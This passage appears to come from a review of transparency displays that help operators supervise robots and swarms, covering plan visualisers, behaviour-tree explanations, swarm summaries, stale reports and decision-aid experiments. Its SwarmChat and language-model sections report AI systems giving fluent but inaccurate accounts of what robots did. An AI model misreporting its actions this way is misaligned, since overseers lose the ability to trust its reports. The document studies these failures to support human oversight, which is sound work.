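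For a flocking swarm like Walker's, the operator must be able to see whether the swarm has settled. The display should show how far the headings differ, how many separate groups there are, and whether both figures are still falling. An arrow for the average heading isn't enough, because if half the robots are flying north-east and half north-west, it points north, where none of them is going. When the robots are changing formation, an indicator that shows only whether they have settled could make the operator wait too long, so a computed best time to intervene would be more useful. In either case, the operator must be free to interrupt, because a swarm drifting towards a no-fly zone can't be left to settle first.

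## Working systems: reading out the state of robots and swarms in real time

To time a command to a swarm well, an operator needs a screen that shows how far the swarm has settled, based on information that is still current. Usually, a program on each robot records a value, such as the robot's position or current task, and a radio link carries it to a ground computer. The computer combines it with values from other robots and displays the result. Each of these steps can lose or distort data.

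The source of the value also matters. If the control software records each action it selects, the screen can show the actual selection. If a second program instead watches the robot and infers why it acted, the screen shows that inference, which can be plausible but wrong. An operator who reads "avoiding obstacle" can't tell from the words whether that was recorded or inferred.

### Lighting up the active plan

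Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, describe ABOD3, a program that draws a robot's plan as a tree and highlights the parts in use. An element flashes when the robot's planner calls it, glows more brightly with repeated calls, and then dims over an interval the user sets. The fading helps because a planner may make thousands of calls a minute, too many to read as a list. Users can also hide branches they don't need.

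The designers tried ABOD3 on R5, a small tracked robot that searches for people. R5's plan has six drives, which are goals with priorities and trigger conditions. For example, Protect Motors takes over when the motors draw too much current, and Sleep shuts the robot down for a while to save its battery. As the planner works, the robot sends text reports over WiFi when each element runs, succeeds or fails, and ABOD3 matches them to the drawing.

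The display reads out the planner's state directly, so if Protect Motors lights up, the planner has selected it. The highlight does not show whether a steep slope or a jammed track raised the current. If the plan is wrong for the situation, the display will still accurately show the robot carrying it out.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether the ABOD3 display helps people who know nothing about the robot. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen, about half of them with ABOD3 beside the picture. They then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know which video they had seen scored the answers from 0 to 6. The average was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it. In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched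 the robot itself, and the averages were 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it.

The display nearly doubled the scores, but they were still only a little above half marks. Some people with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was mapping the room in three dimensions or looking for certain colours. At the science centre, 89 percent of those who saw the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50 percent of those who didn't. Given the scores, some of them were probably overconfident.

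The Sleep drive is an example of a cause that was on the screen but that most viewers missed. It lit up whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, yet only one person who saw this in the video gave it as the reason the robot stopped. This was partly because most people thought the question referred to the short stops in which R5 scanned its surroundings. After Wortham and colleagues reworded the question for the science centre, six people answered it correctly.

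All the participants were observers who gave no commands and had no faults to catch. The experiments are therefore good evidence that showing a live plan helps people understand one simple robot, but only indirect evidence that it helps them supervise it.

Later versions show the plan on a phone or speak it aloud. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes a phone app that draws the top levels of the plan next to the robot in the camera image. A server replaces code numbers with names and removes low-level detail, and the user taps an element to open its branch. In a study of 45 people, the paper reports that those with the app found the robot livelier and friendlier, and that more of them would trust it in their homes. But the paper is inconsistent about which group had the app, and people can like a robot without understanding it. In *The Muttering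 Robot* (Wortham and Rogers), the robot speaks the name of the active element, for situations where a screen is impractical. Understanding improved by a similar amount, but an operator supervising 50 robots would hear 50 voices.

### Behaviour trees and the question "why?"

Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, which has a similar structure to R5's plan. A signal called a tick regularly starts at the top of the tree and travels down its branches. At the ends of the branches, some nodes check a condition and others perform an action. Each node returns success or failure, and an action can also return "running". Two kinds of node direct the ticks:

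- A sequence works through its children from left to right and fails as soon as one of them fails.
- A fallback tries its children from left to right until one succeeds, and fails only if all of them fail.

*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) gives the example of a robot that has to be in a safe area before it takes an object to a goal. The robot's behavior tree is a sequence with two branches. The first is a fallback that checks whether the robot is in the safe area and, if it isn't, moves it there. The second gets the object to the goal. If the first branch fails, the robot is outside the safe area and can't get in. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the robot is safe but can't deliver the object. An operator who saw only "mission failed" would have to investigate both possibilities.

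These statuses are also direct readouts, because the display shows the same signals that control the robot. According to *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021), a node runs only while it receives ticks. The display doesn't show what happens inside a node, so "Move to safe area: failed" could mean a locked door, a flat battery or a wrong map.

A highlighted branch also can't answer a question such as "Why did you end the task instead of repeating it?" Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, built software that can. It works as follows:

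1. While the robot runs, the software saves snapshots of the tree and of the variables it uses.
2. The software builds a causal model, a diagram of which variables and nodes affect which others. It takes this from the structure of the tree and from the designer's account of what each node reads and changes.
3. When someone asks why the robot did A and not B, the software changes values in the model, recalculates everything that depends on them, and keeps the changes that would have led to B.

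In one example, a robot runs a memory exercise with a user and ends it after a wrong answer. The explanation given is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. A caregiver can compare this with how frustrated the user actually seemed, and may conclude that the robot misjudged it.

Love and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated trees. In each of 1,800 runs they flipped one variable, and in 687 of them the robot's behaviour changed. The list of explanations included the flipped variable every time. The software took 0.03 seconds on average and at most 0.37, which is fast enough for live use, although the trees had no more than eight action and condition nodes. The researchers counted a list as correct if the flipped variable appeared anywhere in it, but an operator in a hurry needs the right explanation at the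 top, because a single question about a tree of five nodes can produce eight.

The answers also depend on what the designer wrote down. If the designer forgets to record that an action changes a variable, the search will not include that action among the possible causes of the change. An explanation drawn from the robot's real decision structure can therefore still leave out the real cause.

An operator with several drones needs the same kind of information for all of them at once. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes DroneResponse, which merges the state machines on board all active drones into one diagram. A state machine is a set of named tasks with rules for moving between them. The diagram marks each drone's current task, so an operator could see that six drones are searching and one is returning. The diagram is useful because each drone has distinct,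 named tasks. In a flocking swarm of 200 drones, every drone might be in a single state called "flocking", so the diagram would give the operator almost no useful information, even though it was accurate.

### Projected paths, broken assumptions and self-assessment

A projected path is a line on the map that shows where a robot will go. Software can copy it from the robot's planner or extend the robot's current heading and speed, as the predictive display in Walker's experiment did. Suppose a drone is flying towards a ridge and plans to turn off along a river. The copied path bends at the river, and the extended one runs into the ridge. The copied path is a readout of the drone's plan and stays valid until the drone plans again. The extended path is a forecast, useful for flocking drones because they have no route to copy. Neither path shows why a drone turns, and an operator who mistakes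 the forecast for the plan may intervene to save a drone that was about to turn anyway.

Some of the reasons come from runtime monitors, small programs that check a stated condition while the robot works, such as whether the wind is below the drone's limit. Love and colleagues describe earlier work that added these checks to a behaviour tree as extra nodes. When a condition no longer holds, the robot can predict the failure that will follow and explain it in advance, while the operator still has time to choose another route.

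A monitor shows that a condition has failed, but that failure may not be why the robot acted. For example, a drone may turn back because its battery is low while a wind warning happens to be on. Monitors also can't check assumptions that nobody wrote down.

Robots can also estimate their own chance of success. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, use such estimates to plan for teams of drones, ground vehicles and legged robots. Their software keeps the sum of the failure probabilities of the steps it assigns under a limit. If a task has three steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, the failure probabilities add up to 0.3. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. An operator who saw only "90 percent" beside each step would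 probably be too optimistic about the task, so the display should also show the combined chance of success.

Such an estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 tasks rated at 80 percent succeed. The operator needs it most in unfamiliar conditions, where the robot has the least experience to base it on. Theodorou and colleagues similarly object to robots that alert people only when they detect something abnormal in their own behaviour. A robot may not recognise that it is misbehaving, so the alert may just replace one black box with another. But they add that trouble is often easier to recognise than to diagnose. A robot can report that its sensor readings don't match its map without knowing why, and that may be enough to make the operator look.

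### Controllers with no readable plan

All these methods rely on parts that engineers named in advance, such as a drive, a node or an assumption. A learned controller may have no such parts. It is typically a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings directly into movements, using a very large number of weights learned in training. Software can record every number inside the network, but none of them comes with a label such as "going round the obstacle".

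One way to explain such a controller is to train a simpler model to imitate it. Love and colleagues describe several such projects, including some that fit a decision tree to the robot's behaviour and take explanations from the tree. These explanations are reconstructions of how the controller chose its action. Suppose the tree chooses the same action as the network 97 times out of 100. The other three cases may well be the unusual ones, such as dust on the camera, when an operator is most likely to ask for a reason. Even when the actions match, the tree may base its choice on different variables. If the robot has met obstacles only in the shade, the tree might attribute a stop to darkness. Love and colleagues warn that methods without a causal model can mistake a variable that accompanies the cause for the cause itself.

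Their own method doesn't explain what happens inside a network either. If a behaviour tree contained a learned skill for grasping a cup, the method could in principle explain why the tree called the skill, but not why the hand closed too early.

Other recent systems avoid the problem by putting a readable plan between the user's request and the robot's movements. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a user asks a robot for a household task, such as setting a table, and sees the sequence of basic actions it will carry out. Participants rated this version as more transparent than one without the plan, and 19 of them said seeing the steps improved their understanding. Some used the steps to find where the plan differed from their request. Participants could also edit the plan, so the ratings may partly reflect the added control. A plan like this is a real readout of what the robot will do next, but it doesn't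 show why the system chose those steps.

### Summarising a swarm

In a large swarm, even a perfect readout of every robot gives the operator too much to read. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that a high-level view could show all the robots as one entity, with averages from each machine. Designers have several ways to do this:

- **Centre and spread.** The software calculates the mean position and the standard deviation, which measures how far the robots typically are from the mean. The summary stays the same size for ten robots or a thousand, but it hides the shape of the swarm and any groups within it.
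- **Outline.** The software draws a boundary around the outermost robots. This shows how much ground the swarm spans, but one stray robot can stretch it, and the inside may be mostly empty.
- **Clusters.** The software groups robots that are close together and shows each group as a marker with a count. The number of groups depends on how large a gap the designer chooses as the dividing line.
- **Density map.** The software divides the ground into squares and colours each by the number of robots in it. Gaps and crowds become visible, while headings and individual robots disappear.

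All four report where the robots are and leave the operator to work out why.

Augmented reality can show each robot individually and attach information to it. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes an interface that draws an arrow for the heading and a line of text for the current task over each robot. A second version puts robot icons, information about objects and a log of events at the edges of the screen, and a third combines the two. Labels on the robots save the operator from matching names to machines, but the number of labels grows with the number of robots. Patel (2020), in *Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, cites laboratory studies that put the span of human attention at seven entities, give or take two. With 50 robots, it would make more sense to label groups, or only the robots in trouble.

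### A stuck group that the average hides

Suppose an operator sends 50 robots down a valley, and 45 have reached 100 metres while five are stuck at the start. The mean position is (45 × 100 + 5 × 0)/50, or 90 metres. The front robots are 10 metres from the mean and the stuck ones are 90 metres from it, so the standard deviation is the square root of (45 × 10² + 5 × 90²)/50, or 30 metres. A display of centre and spread would show a swarm slightly behind schedule and rather spread out.

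A swarm with nothing wrong could produce exactly the same figures. If the operator had ordered the robots to advance in two equal groups, 25 of them might be at 60 metres and 25 at 120 metres:

| Cue | 45 robots at 100 m, 5 stuck at 0 m | 25 robots at 60 m, 25 at 120 m |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 m | 90 m |
| Standard deviation | 30 m | 30 m |
| Median | 100 m | 90 m |
| Rearmost robot | 0 m | 60 m |
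| Length of outline | 100 m | 60 m |
| Clusters | 45 and 5 | 25 and 25 |

The median differs from the mean in the first case, but few operators would infer from this that five robots had been left behind. The rearmost position is more useful, but it would be the same whether one robot or five were still at the start. The outline has the same weakness. A density map would show both groups, but if the colour fades in proportion to the count, the stuck group would be only a ninth as intense as the main one and might be hard to see. A designer who tidied the display by removing the rearmost tenth of the robots as outliers would remove these five.

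The best single addition is the list of clusters with their counts. It doesn't show that the five robots are stuck, because the operator might have told them to guard the start. To show that they are stuck, the display also needs their recent movement and their orders, as in "5 robots at 0 m, ordered to advance, no movement for 90 seconds". This single line needs to appear only when a group falls behind. It wouldn't show whether the robots are in mud or have lost contact with their neighbours, but the operator would know where to look.

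### When reports are missing or late

The stuck robots may also be the ones that can't report. If the obstacle holding up the five also blocks their radios, the ground computer receives only 45 positions, all at 100 metres. The mean rises from 90 to 100 metres and the standard deviation falls from 30 to zero, so the swarm appears to be doing better because the stuck robots are missing from the data. To prevent this misreading, the display can show "45 of 50 reporting" beside the mean and keep the last known positions of the other five on the map, with the age of each report. If the missing robots could be anywhere between 0 and 100 metres, the software can also show that the mean lies between 90 and 100.

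Limited bandwidth causes a similar problem even when every radio works. Suppose only ten of the 50 robots can report in each update and the software picks them at random. There is about a 31 percent chance that none of the five stuck robots reports in a given update. If the robots take turns instead, the operator hears from all of them within five updates, but some positions will then be four updates old.

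A robot's last reported position quickly becomes unreliable. A drone that flies at up to 5 metres per second and has not reported for 20 seconds could be anywhere within 100 metres of its last position. State estimation software usually handles this by predicting where the robot should be now and correcting the prediction when a new measurement arrives, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. For example, the prediction might be 100 metres with a standard error of 20 metres, and the measurement 80 metres with a standard error of 10 metres. If the two errors are independent, the measurement gets four times the weight, because weight is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error. The estimate is then (100 + 4 × 80)/5, or 84 metres, with a standard error of about 9 metres.

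If a report takes ten seconds to arrive, the software has to apply it to the drone's position ten seconds ago and then predict forward to the present. Otherwise a drone flying at 5 metres per second would jump back 50 metres on the screen. When robots pass on one another's reports, the same measurement can arrive by two routes, and if the software counts it twice, it will overstate the certainty of its estimate.

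Estimates reconstruct a robot's state, and they fail when the robot stops behaving as predicted. If a drone lands in a tree, its icon may keep moving across the map until the software stops estimating its position. Drawing a growing circle around the icon would show the operator that the drone's position is increasingly uncertain.

Some swarms avoid sending every robot's report to the ground. Each robot repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours' until they all hold roughly the same value, which any one of them can report. This saves bandwidth, but it fails when the swarm splits. The 45 robots at the front would agree on 100 metres, the five at the back would agree on 0, and an operator in contact only with the front would see complete agreement.

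### SwarmChat

A language model could relieve the operator of much of this reading by turning commands into instructions for the robots, and robot data into sentences. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) is an early version of such a system. It controls three small wheeled robots and sends each command to whichever one the user selects, so it cannot yet direct a swarm that coordinates through local rules.

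The user types keywords such as "move", "forward" and "patrol", and the software proposes four commands, each with a similarity score. Before anything moves, the user picks one, accepts or changes the suggested way of sending it (text, voice or direct driving), and chooses a robot. The screen can then show which commands the software sent and which the robots received.

The similarity score is a poor guide to whether a command is right. It measures how many words the command shares with the keywords, on a scale from 0.6 to 1. If every word counts equally, "Move forward and patrol" scores 0.90 for the three keywords above. "Move left and patrol" sends the robot in a direction the user didn't ask for, yet it scores 0.76, while "Patrol the area" scores 0.68.

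In a small evaluation, Eumi and colleagues tried various combinations of keywords but ran no user study. They report high user satisfaction in their abstract, but the software assigns the satisfaction levels by formula. In one test, the command was "run right". The task-planning module recorded that it would execute "run right", but the intention-recognition module recorded "Patrol mode activated". Both messages are clear and well formed, so a user who saw only the second would have had no reason to doubt it.

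### A language model inside logical rules

Chen, Zhu and colleagues use the language model more narrowly, in a system that plans emergency work at a chemical plant, such as putting out fires and rescuing people. The robots, which they call a swarm, are a fleet in the terms used here because a central computer and the operators' tablets plan for them.

The rules are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One rule states that whenever the robots find a trapped person, they must eventually inspect the scene and then carry out a rescue. Others put rescues before fires. Experts write the rules, and software turns them into an automaton, a diagram of all the stages a mission can pass through, with arrows for the permitted moves. The operator can step in at several points:

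1. Image-recognition software labels what the robots' cameras see. The operator can correct the labels.
2. The system decides whether each object is a task, such as a fire, or a resource, such as water. The operator can change this too.
3. The automaton limits the order of the tasks, and the language model proposes steps for each one, often with alternatives. For a fire, it might propose covering it with a metal mesh or spraying it with water. The operator chooses between them or asks for changes by text or voice.
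4. A scheduling program assigns the steps to robots. The operator can drag a step to a different robot, or draw an area for the robots to search.
5. During the mission, the automaton on the screen shows which tasks are finished, in progress or still to come, and whether the mission can still be completed within the rules. A timeline beside it shows when each task ran.

The first two checks matter most for safety, because the logic relies on the labels being correct. In one case, the system labelled a disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and an expert's correction made it possible to rescue a badly injured person. In another, it labelled green smoke as a resource until an expert reclassified it as a toxic gas fire. With the wrong label, the automaton could have shown no rule violations while the robots did nothing about the gas.

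"Eventually" also sets no deadline. A robot still on its way to a casualty after an hour hasn't broken the rule, so the automaton would show that success is still possible. The operator has to notice from the timeline that the rescue is late, unless the experts write time limits into the rules.

In simulations with 40 robots, the system completed 96 percent of its tasks, compared with 76 percent for the best alternative. When the researchers removed human verification, the score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. This is good evidence that the operator's corrections matter. In one 11-minute mission, though, the operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, most often to identify or verify what the cameras had found.

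Eighteen volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, also planned missions both with the system and by hand. The non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 seconds by hand to 48 with the system. The abstract gives a 49 percent fall in physiological stress, but in the results section that figure is for ratings on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, and the fall in stress is 11.2 percent. Because the study compared automatic with manual planning, it doesn't show how much the automaton display contributed or whether people using it noticed errors.

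The researchers then ran the system on eight real robots, with three operators, in a model plant of 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes. Cameras around the site tracked the robots' positions and a local WiFi network connected the robots, so the trial avoided most problems with missing and late reports. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes continuous communication, which a real disaster may not allow.

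### Fluent accounts that may be false

Using a language model to write a plan is less risky than using one to explain what the robots have done, because the operator can read a plan before the robots follow it, and other software can check it against rules. If an operator asks why a group turned back, a language model may generate the answer "to avoid the smoke" even when the robots' records contain nothing about smoke, and that answer would read just as well as a true one.

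Love and colleagues describe a system that gives a language model the behaviour tree, its current state and any broken assumptions so that it can answer users' questions. They point out that nothing guarantees the answer matches the tree's actual reasoning. In a follow-up study by other researchers, people found the language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than sentences from a fixed template. Love and colleagues also report that, in their own comparison, searching the causal model gave more correct answers than a language model and was faster. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but an operator still can't tell from the wording whether an answer is based on the robots' records or is a plausible guess.

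A designer can reduce the risk by having the language model interpret the question while other software takes the answer from the log. Each statement can then link to the record behind it, and the display can mark anything without a record as an inference. A true statement can still leave out something important. "The swarm has advanced 90 metres on average" would match the log even if five robots had never left the start, so the software also has to check for stragglers and missing reports before it writes such a sentence.

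## Experiments: accepting or rejecting a decision aid's advice

Any software that advises an operator will sometimes be wrong, for example by giving a fluent but false explanation, and the operator has to notice the error before acting on the advice. Psychologists have studied this with a task in which an imperfect decision aid recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, and the participant accepts the advice or picks the other vehicle. Most of these experiments come from one laboratory at the University of Western Australia. The experimenters know the right answer for every mission, so they can measure how a display affects people's decisions. However, participants don't supervise a moving robot in these experiments. They only choose a vehicle and go on to the next mission.

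### Choosing between two vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a typical experiment. A map shows a search area and two vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail. Each vehicle has three numbers, all better when lower: its time to the destination, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would use. The weights of these numbers differ from mission to mission. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent, the first number matters far more than the others, but with 45, 45 and 10 the participant has to compare at least two. Symbols on the map mark conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's numbers only if they lie on its route. The participant has 25 seconds to decide.

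The aid, called the Recommender, does the same calculation and presents its choice as Plan A. The low-transparency display shows little more than how much weight the aid gives each number, by using taller table rows for the heavier weights. The high-transparency display adds:

- labels showing which vehicle the aid rates "better" and which "poorer" on each number
- bar graphs of the scores that the aid calculated, with a green outline around the better one
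- a symbol above each bar for every condition that the aid included, with the amount it added or subtracted

The low display roughly matches SAT Level 1, and the high display covers all three levels.

The aid gives wrong advice when it misses a condition or miscalculates its effect. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a drone's journey but the aid adds only 10. With the high display, the participant can see the 10 on the graph and compare it with the 14 on the map. If the aid missed the storm, the graph has no storm symbol. With the low display, the participant has to work out the scores from the map. Both displays show everything needed to catch the mistake. On some missions the aid makes an error too small to change the answer, so participants who reject the advice whenever they spot a discrepancy will sometimes be wrong.

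### Hits, correct rejections, sensitivity and bias

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. Researchers need both, because an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate but rejects none of the wrong recommendations.

They combine the two rates in measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the operator tells correct from wrong recommendations:

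d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A d′ of zero means the operator accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice. Bias, written c, is minus half the sum of the z values of the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice.

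Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 wrong. With a plain display, an operator accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones. A richer display raises the hit rate to 90 percent and leaves the correct rejection rate at 60:

| Measure | Plain display | Richer display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
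| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 76 | 84 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.51 |

Sensitivity has risen by about 40 percent, but the operator still accepts eight wrong recommendations. A paper could truthfully report that the richer display made operators better at telling good advice from bad, and a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that operators caught more errors.

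The stronger bias towards accepting advice is sensible if all mistakes are equally serious, because the aid is mostly reliable. An operator who accepted all 100 recommendations would be right 80 times, compared with 76 times with the plain display. The richer display cuts mistakes by a third, from 24 to 16. But suppose that accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, because it sends a vehicle into danger. If each wrong acceptance counts as ten mistakes, the total falls only from 96 to 88.

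### Early experiments with conflicting results

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, compared three displays in a similar task, where the participant chose between two plans for a team of uncrewed vehicles. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the aid's reasons, as text and as a wheel whose wedges showed how factors such as speed and coverage affected the recommendation. The third also listed what the aid was unsure about. Bhaskara gives the results in the 2017 review, from which the figures for the basic display follow by subtraction:

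| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons improved both rates. The statements of uncertainty did not significantly change the hit rate, but they helped participants reject wrong advice. Neither addition slowed decisions or raised workload.

No later vehicle experiment described here found such a large gain in correct rejections. One possible reason is that Mercado's aid sometimes gave wrong recommendations but always gave accurate supporting information, so participants could rely on that information to reject the wrong ones. The Recommender's errors also appear in its displayed reasoning, so participants have to check that reasoning against the map. If a real aid's assessment of a situation were wrong, its explanation would probably contain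 the same error.

Stowers and colleagues (2020) used a similar choice between two plans, with displays that added information in steps, up to projected success and uncertainty. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency in this study led people to use the advice more accurately without taking longer or increasing their workload. In a preliminary 2016 report of the work, which Bhaskara reviewed, the fullest display had the highest hit rate but also the lowest usability ratings. The report did not give the statistics needed to tell whether either difference was more than chance.

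Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues found the reverse in 2021. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the aid, less likely to reject its wrong advice, and less able to tell right advice from wrong (lower sensitivity). Later experiments did not replicate the loss of sensitivity, but several found the same shift towards agreeing.

### When the aid is usually right

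The laboratory next varied how often the aid failed. In the experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people, mostly students, used an aid that was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. Half saw the scores the aid had calculated, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's information was accurate. They scored a hit only if they got both right, which made it harder to score one by agreeing blindly.

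Showing the calculation raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 percent and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Workload fell from 57.6 to 53.0 on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale. The benefit was greater with the less reliable aid. Participants who saw only the scores had fewer hits with that aid than with the better one, but those who saw the calculation did about equally well with both.

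Seeing the calculation did not help participants catch errors. With the more reliable aid, those who saw it rejected 65 percent of wrong recommendations, while those who saw only the scores rejected 67 percent. With the less reliable aid, participants who saw the calculation caught more errors, rejecting 76 percent of wrong recommendations. This fits the idea that people check an aid less when checking rarely finds an error.

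The evidence for that pattern is fairly weak. The test of whether reliability changed the effect of transparency on correct rejections was not significant. With 120 missions and 90 percent reliability, each participant also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so the individual rates are imprecise. Any experiment on a highly reliable aid would have the same problem, because participants would need to complete thousands of missions to see enough errors to measure.

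### Confidence labels

An aid that can estimate its own accuracy could show the operator when to check its advice. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 students and an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency one. For about half of the students, a label showed whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The experimenters explained that the aid was right 90 percent of the time when "highly" confident and 60 percent when "somewhat" confident, which was true.

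The high display helped on almost every measure:

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

This is close to the invented example. Of the 25 wrong recommendations in each set of 100, participants accepted about seven with either display. Their overall accuracy works out at about 83 percent with the low display and 87 percent with the high one. They had also scored about 83 percent in 20 practice missions without the aid. So the aid with the low display barely improved their accuracy, although the comparison is rough because they were still learning during practice.

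The confidence labels affected how readily participants agreed with the aid, but made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. When advice was labelled "somewhat" confident, participants accepted 87 percent of correct advice and rejected 74 percent of wrong advice. When it was labelled "highly" confident, they accepted 91 percent of correct advice and rejected 64 percent of wrong advice. These gains and losses cancelled out, and the labels didn't make participants better at telling good advice from bad. High transparency didn't change this pattern, although the researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt participants to look harder at the graph.

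An earlier experiment on aircraft icing, by McGuirl and Sarter, found that pilots who saw how confident the aid was followed its wrong advice less often. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the icing aid was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots gained by doing the opposite of what it advised. When low-confidence advice is right 60 percent of the time, the right response is less obvious, and the operator has to work out the answer without help from the label. A high-confidence label can also mislead operators. The students accepted more than a third of the wrong recommendations that carried one.

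### Letting operators choose

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let students choose whether to see the aid's explanation, on the theory that people who request information expect it to be worth reading and so might read it more carefully. They compared this with missions in which the display was fixed at low or high transparency. The aid was right 80 percent of the time.

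In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before choosing a display. They chose the high-transparency display on 39 percent of missions. In the second, 88 students started each mission with the low-transparency display and could click to switch to the high one, which they did on 43 percent of missions. The extra information appeared immediately and caused little clutter, so the low figures suggest that people were avoiding the effort of reading it. Students varied widely, though. In the second experiment, 21 never switched to the high display and 12 switched every time.

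In the first experiment, students tended to choose high transparency on missions they found harder. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty and the others 3.9. But they chose it about as often on missions marked high-risk as on those marked low-risk, even though mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus. An operator who goes by how difficult a mission feels may not open the explanation when a mission looks easy but a mistake would have serious consequences.

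Letting students choose the display did not make them better at telling good advice from bad than either fixed display did. In the first experiment, choosing also came with higher workload ratings. Students tended to choose the high display on harder missions, so simply comparing accuracy with and without it would be misleading. The results therefore don't prove that students should have chosen it more often.

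The same experiments did not replicate the laboratory's main finding. The fixed high display raised hit rates in both experiments, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between the displays in either. The researchers had calculated that 73 participants would give them a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they had found before.

They suggest several reasons for the difference from earlier results. In the first experiment, students could study the mission before the advice appeared, and low and high displays alternated unpredictably, which may have stopped them from developing a routine for reading the graph. The second experiment removed both features, and its results were closer to the earlier ones. The high display gave no advantage to students who used it in the first block of 50 missions, but those who used it in the last block had higher sensitivity and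 decided faster than those who had the low display then. People may therefore need practice before the extra information helps, but the last-block comparison involves only about 30 students per display, so this needs a proper test.

### Removing the recommendation

Every display described so far combined a recommendation with information about it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) also tested the information without a recommendation. Its 142 students saw either no extra information, the aid's calculated scores, or the scores and how the aid had reached them. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The researchers expected people to use the information better without a recommendation, because a recommendation could lead them to stop thinking.

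Recommendations raised students' accuracy from 85 to 89 percent. Extra information raised it further, to 91 percent, when students had a recommendation, but made no significant difference when they had none. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that extra information improved decisions only alongside a recommendation. This goes slightly beyond their data, because the benefit did not differ significantly between the two situations. Extra information may still have a smaller benefit without a recommendation.

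There was weak evidence that recommendations discourage checking. Students correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate on 94 percent of missions without a recommendation and 93 percent with one. Even if it is real, this one-point difference hardly justifies removing advice that improved accuracy by four points.

The claim that "higher transparency reduced decision time" also depends on what the full display is compared with. Students took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct choice with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the scores alone, and 15.7 seconds with the scores and the calculation. Adding the calculation to the scores made correct choices faster, but students were fastest with neither. A bare score may take longer because the reader has to work out where it came from.

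### Warnings and advance explanations

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested whether feedback could prompt people to check more carefully. Some participants in the vehicle task received feedback when their trust in the aid was inappropriate. It told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but not which number to compare with the map. The feedback did not improve their use of the advice or increase the benefit of high transparency, which again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

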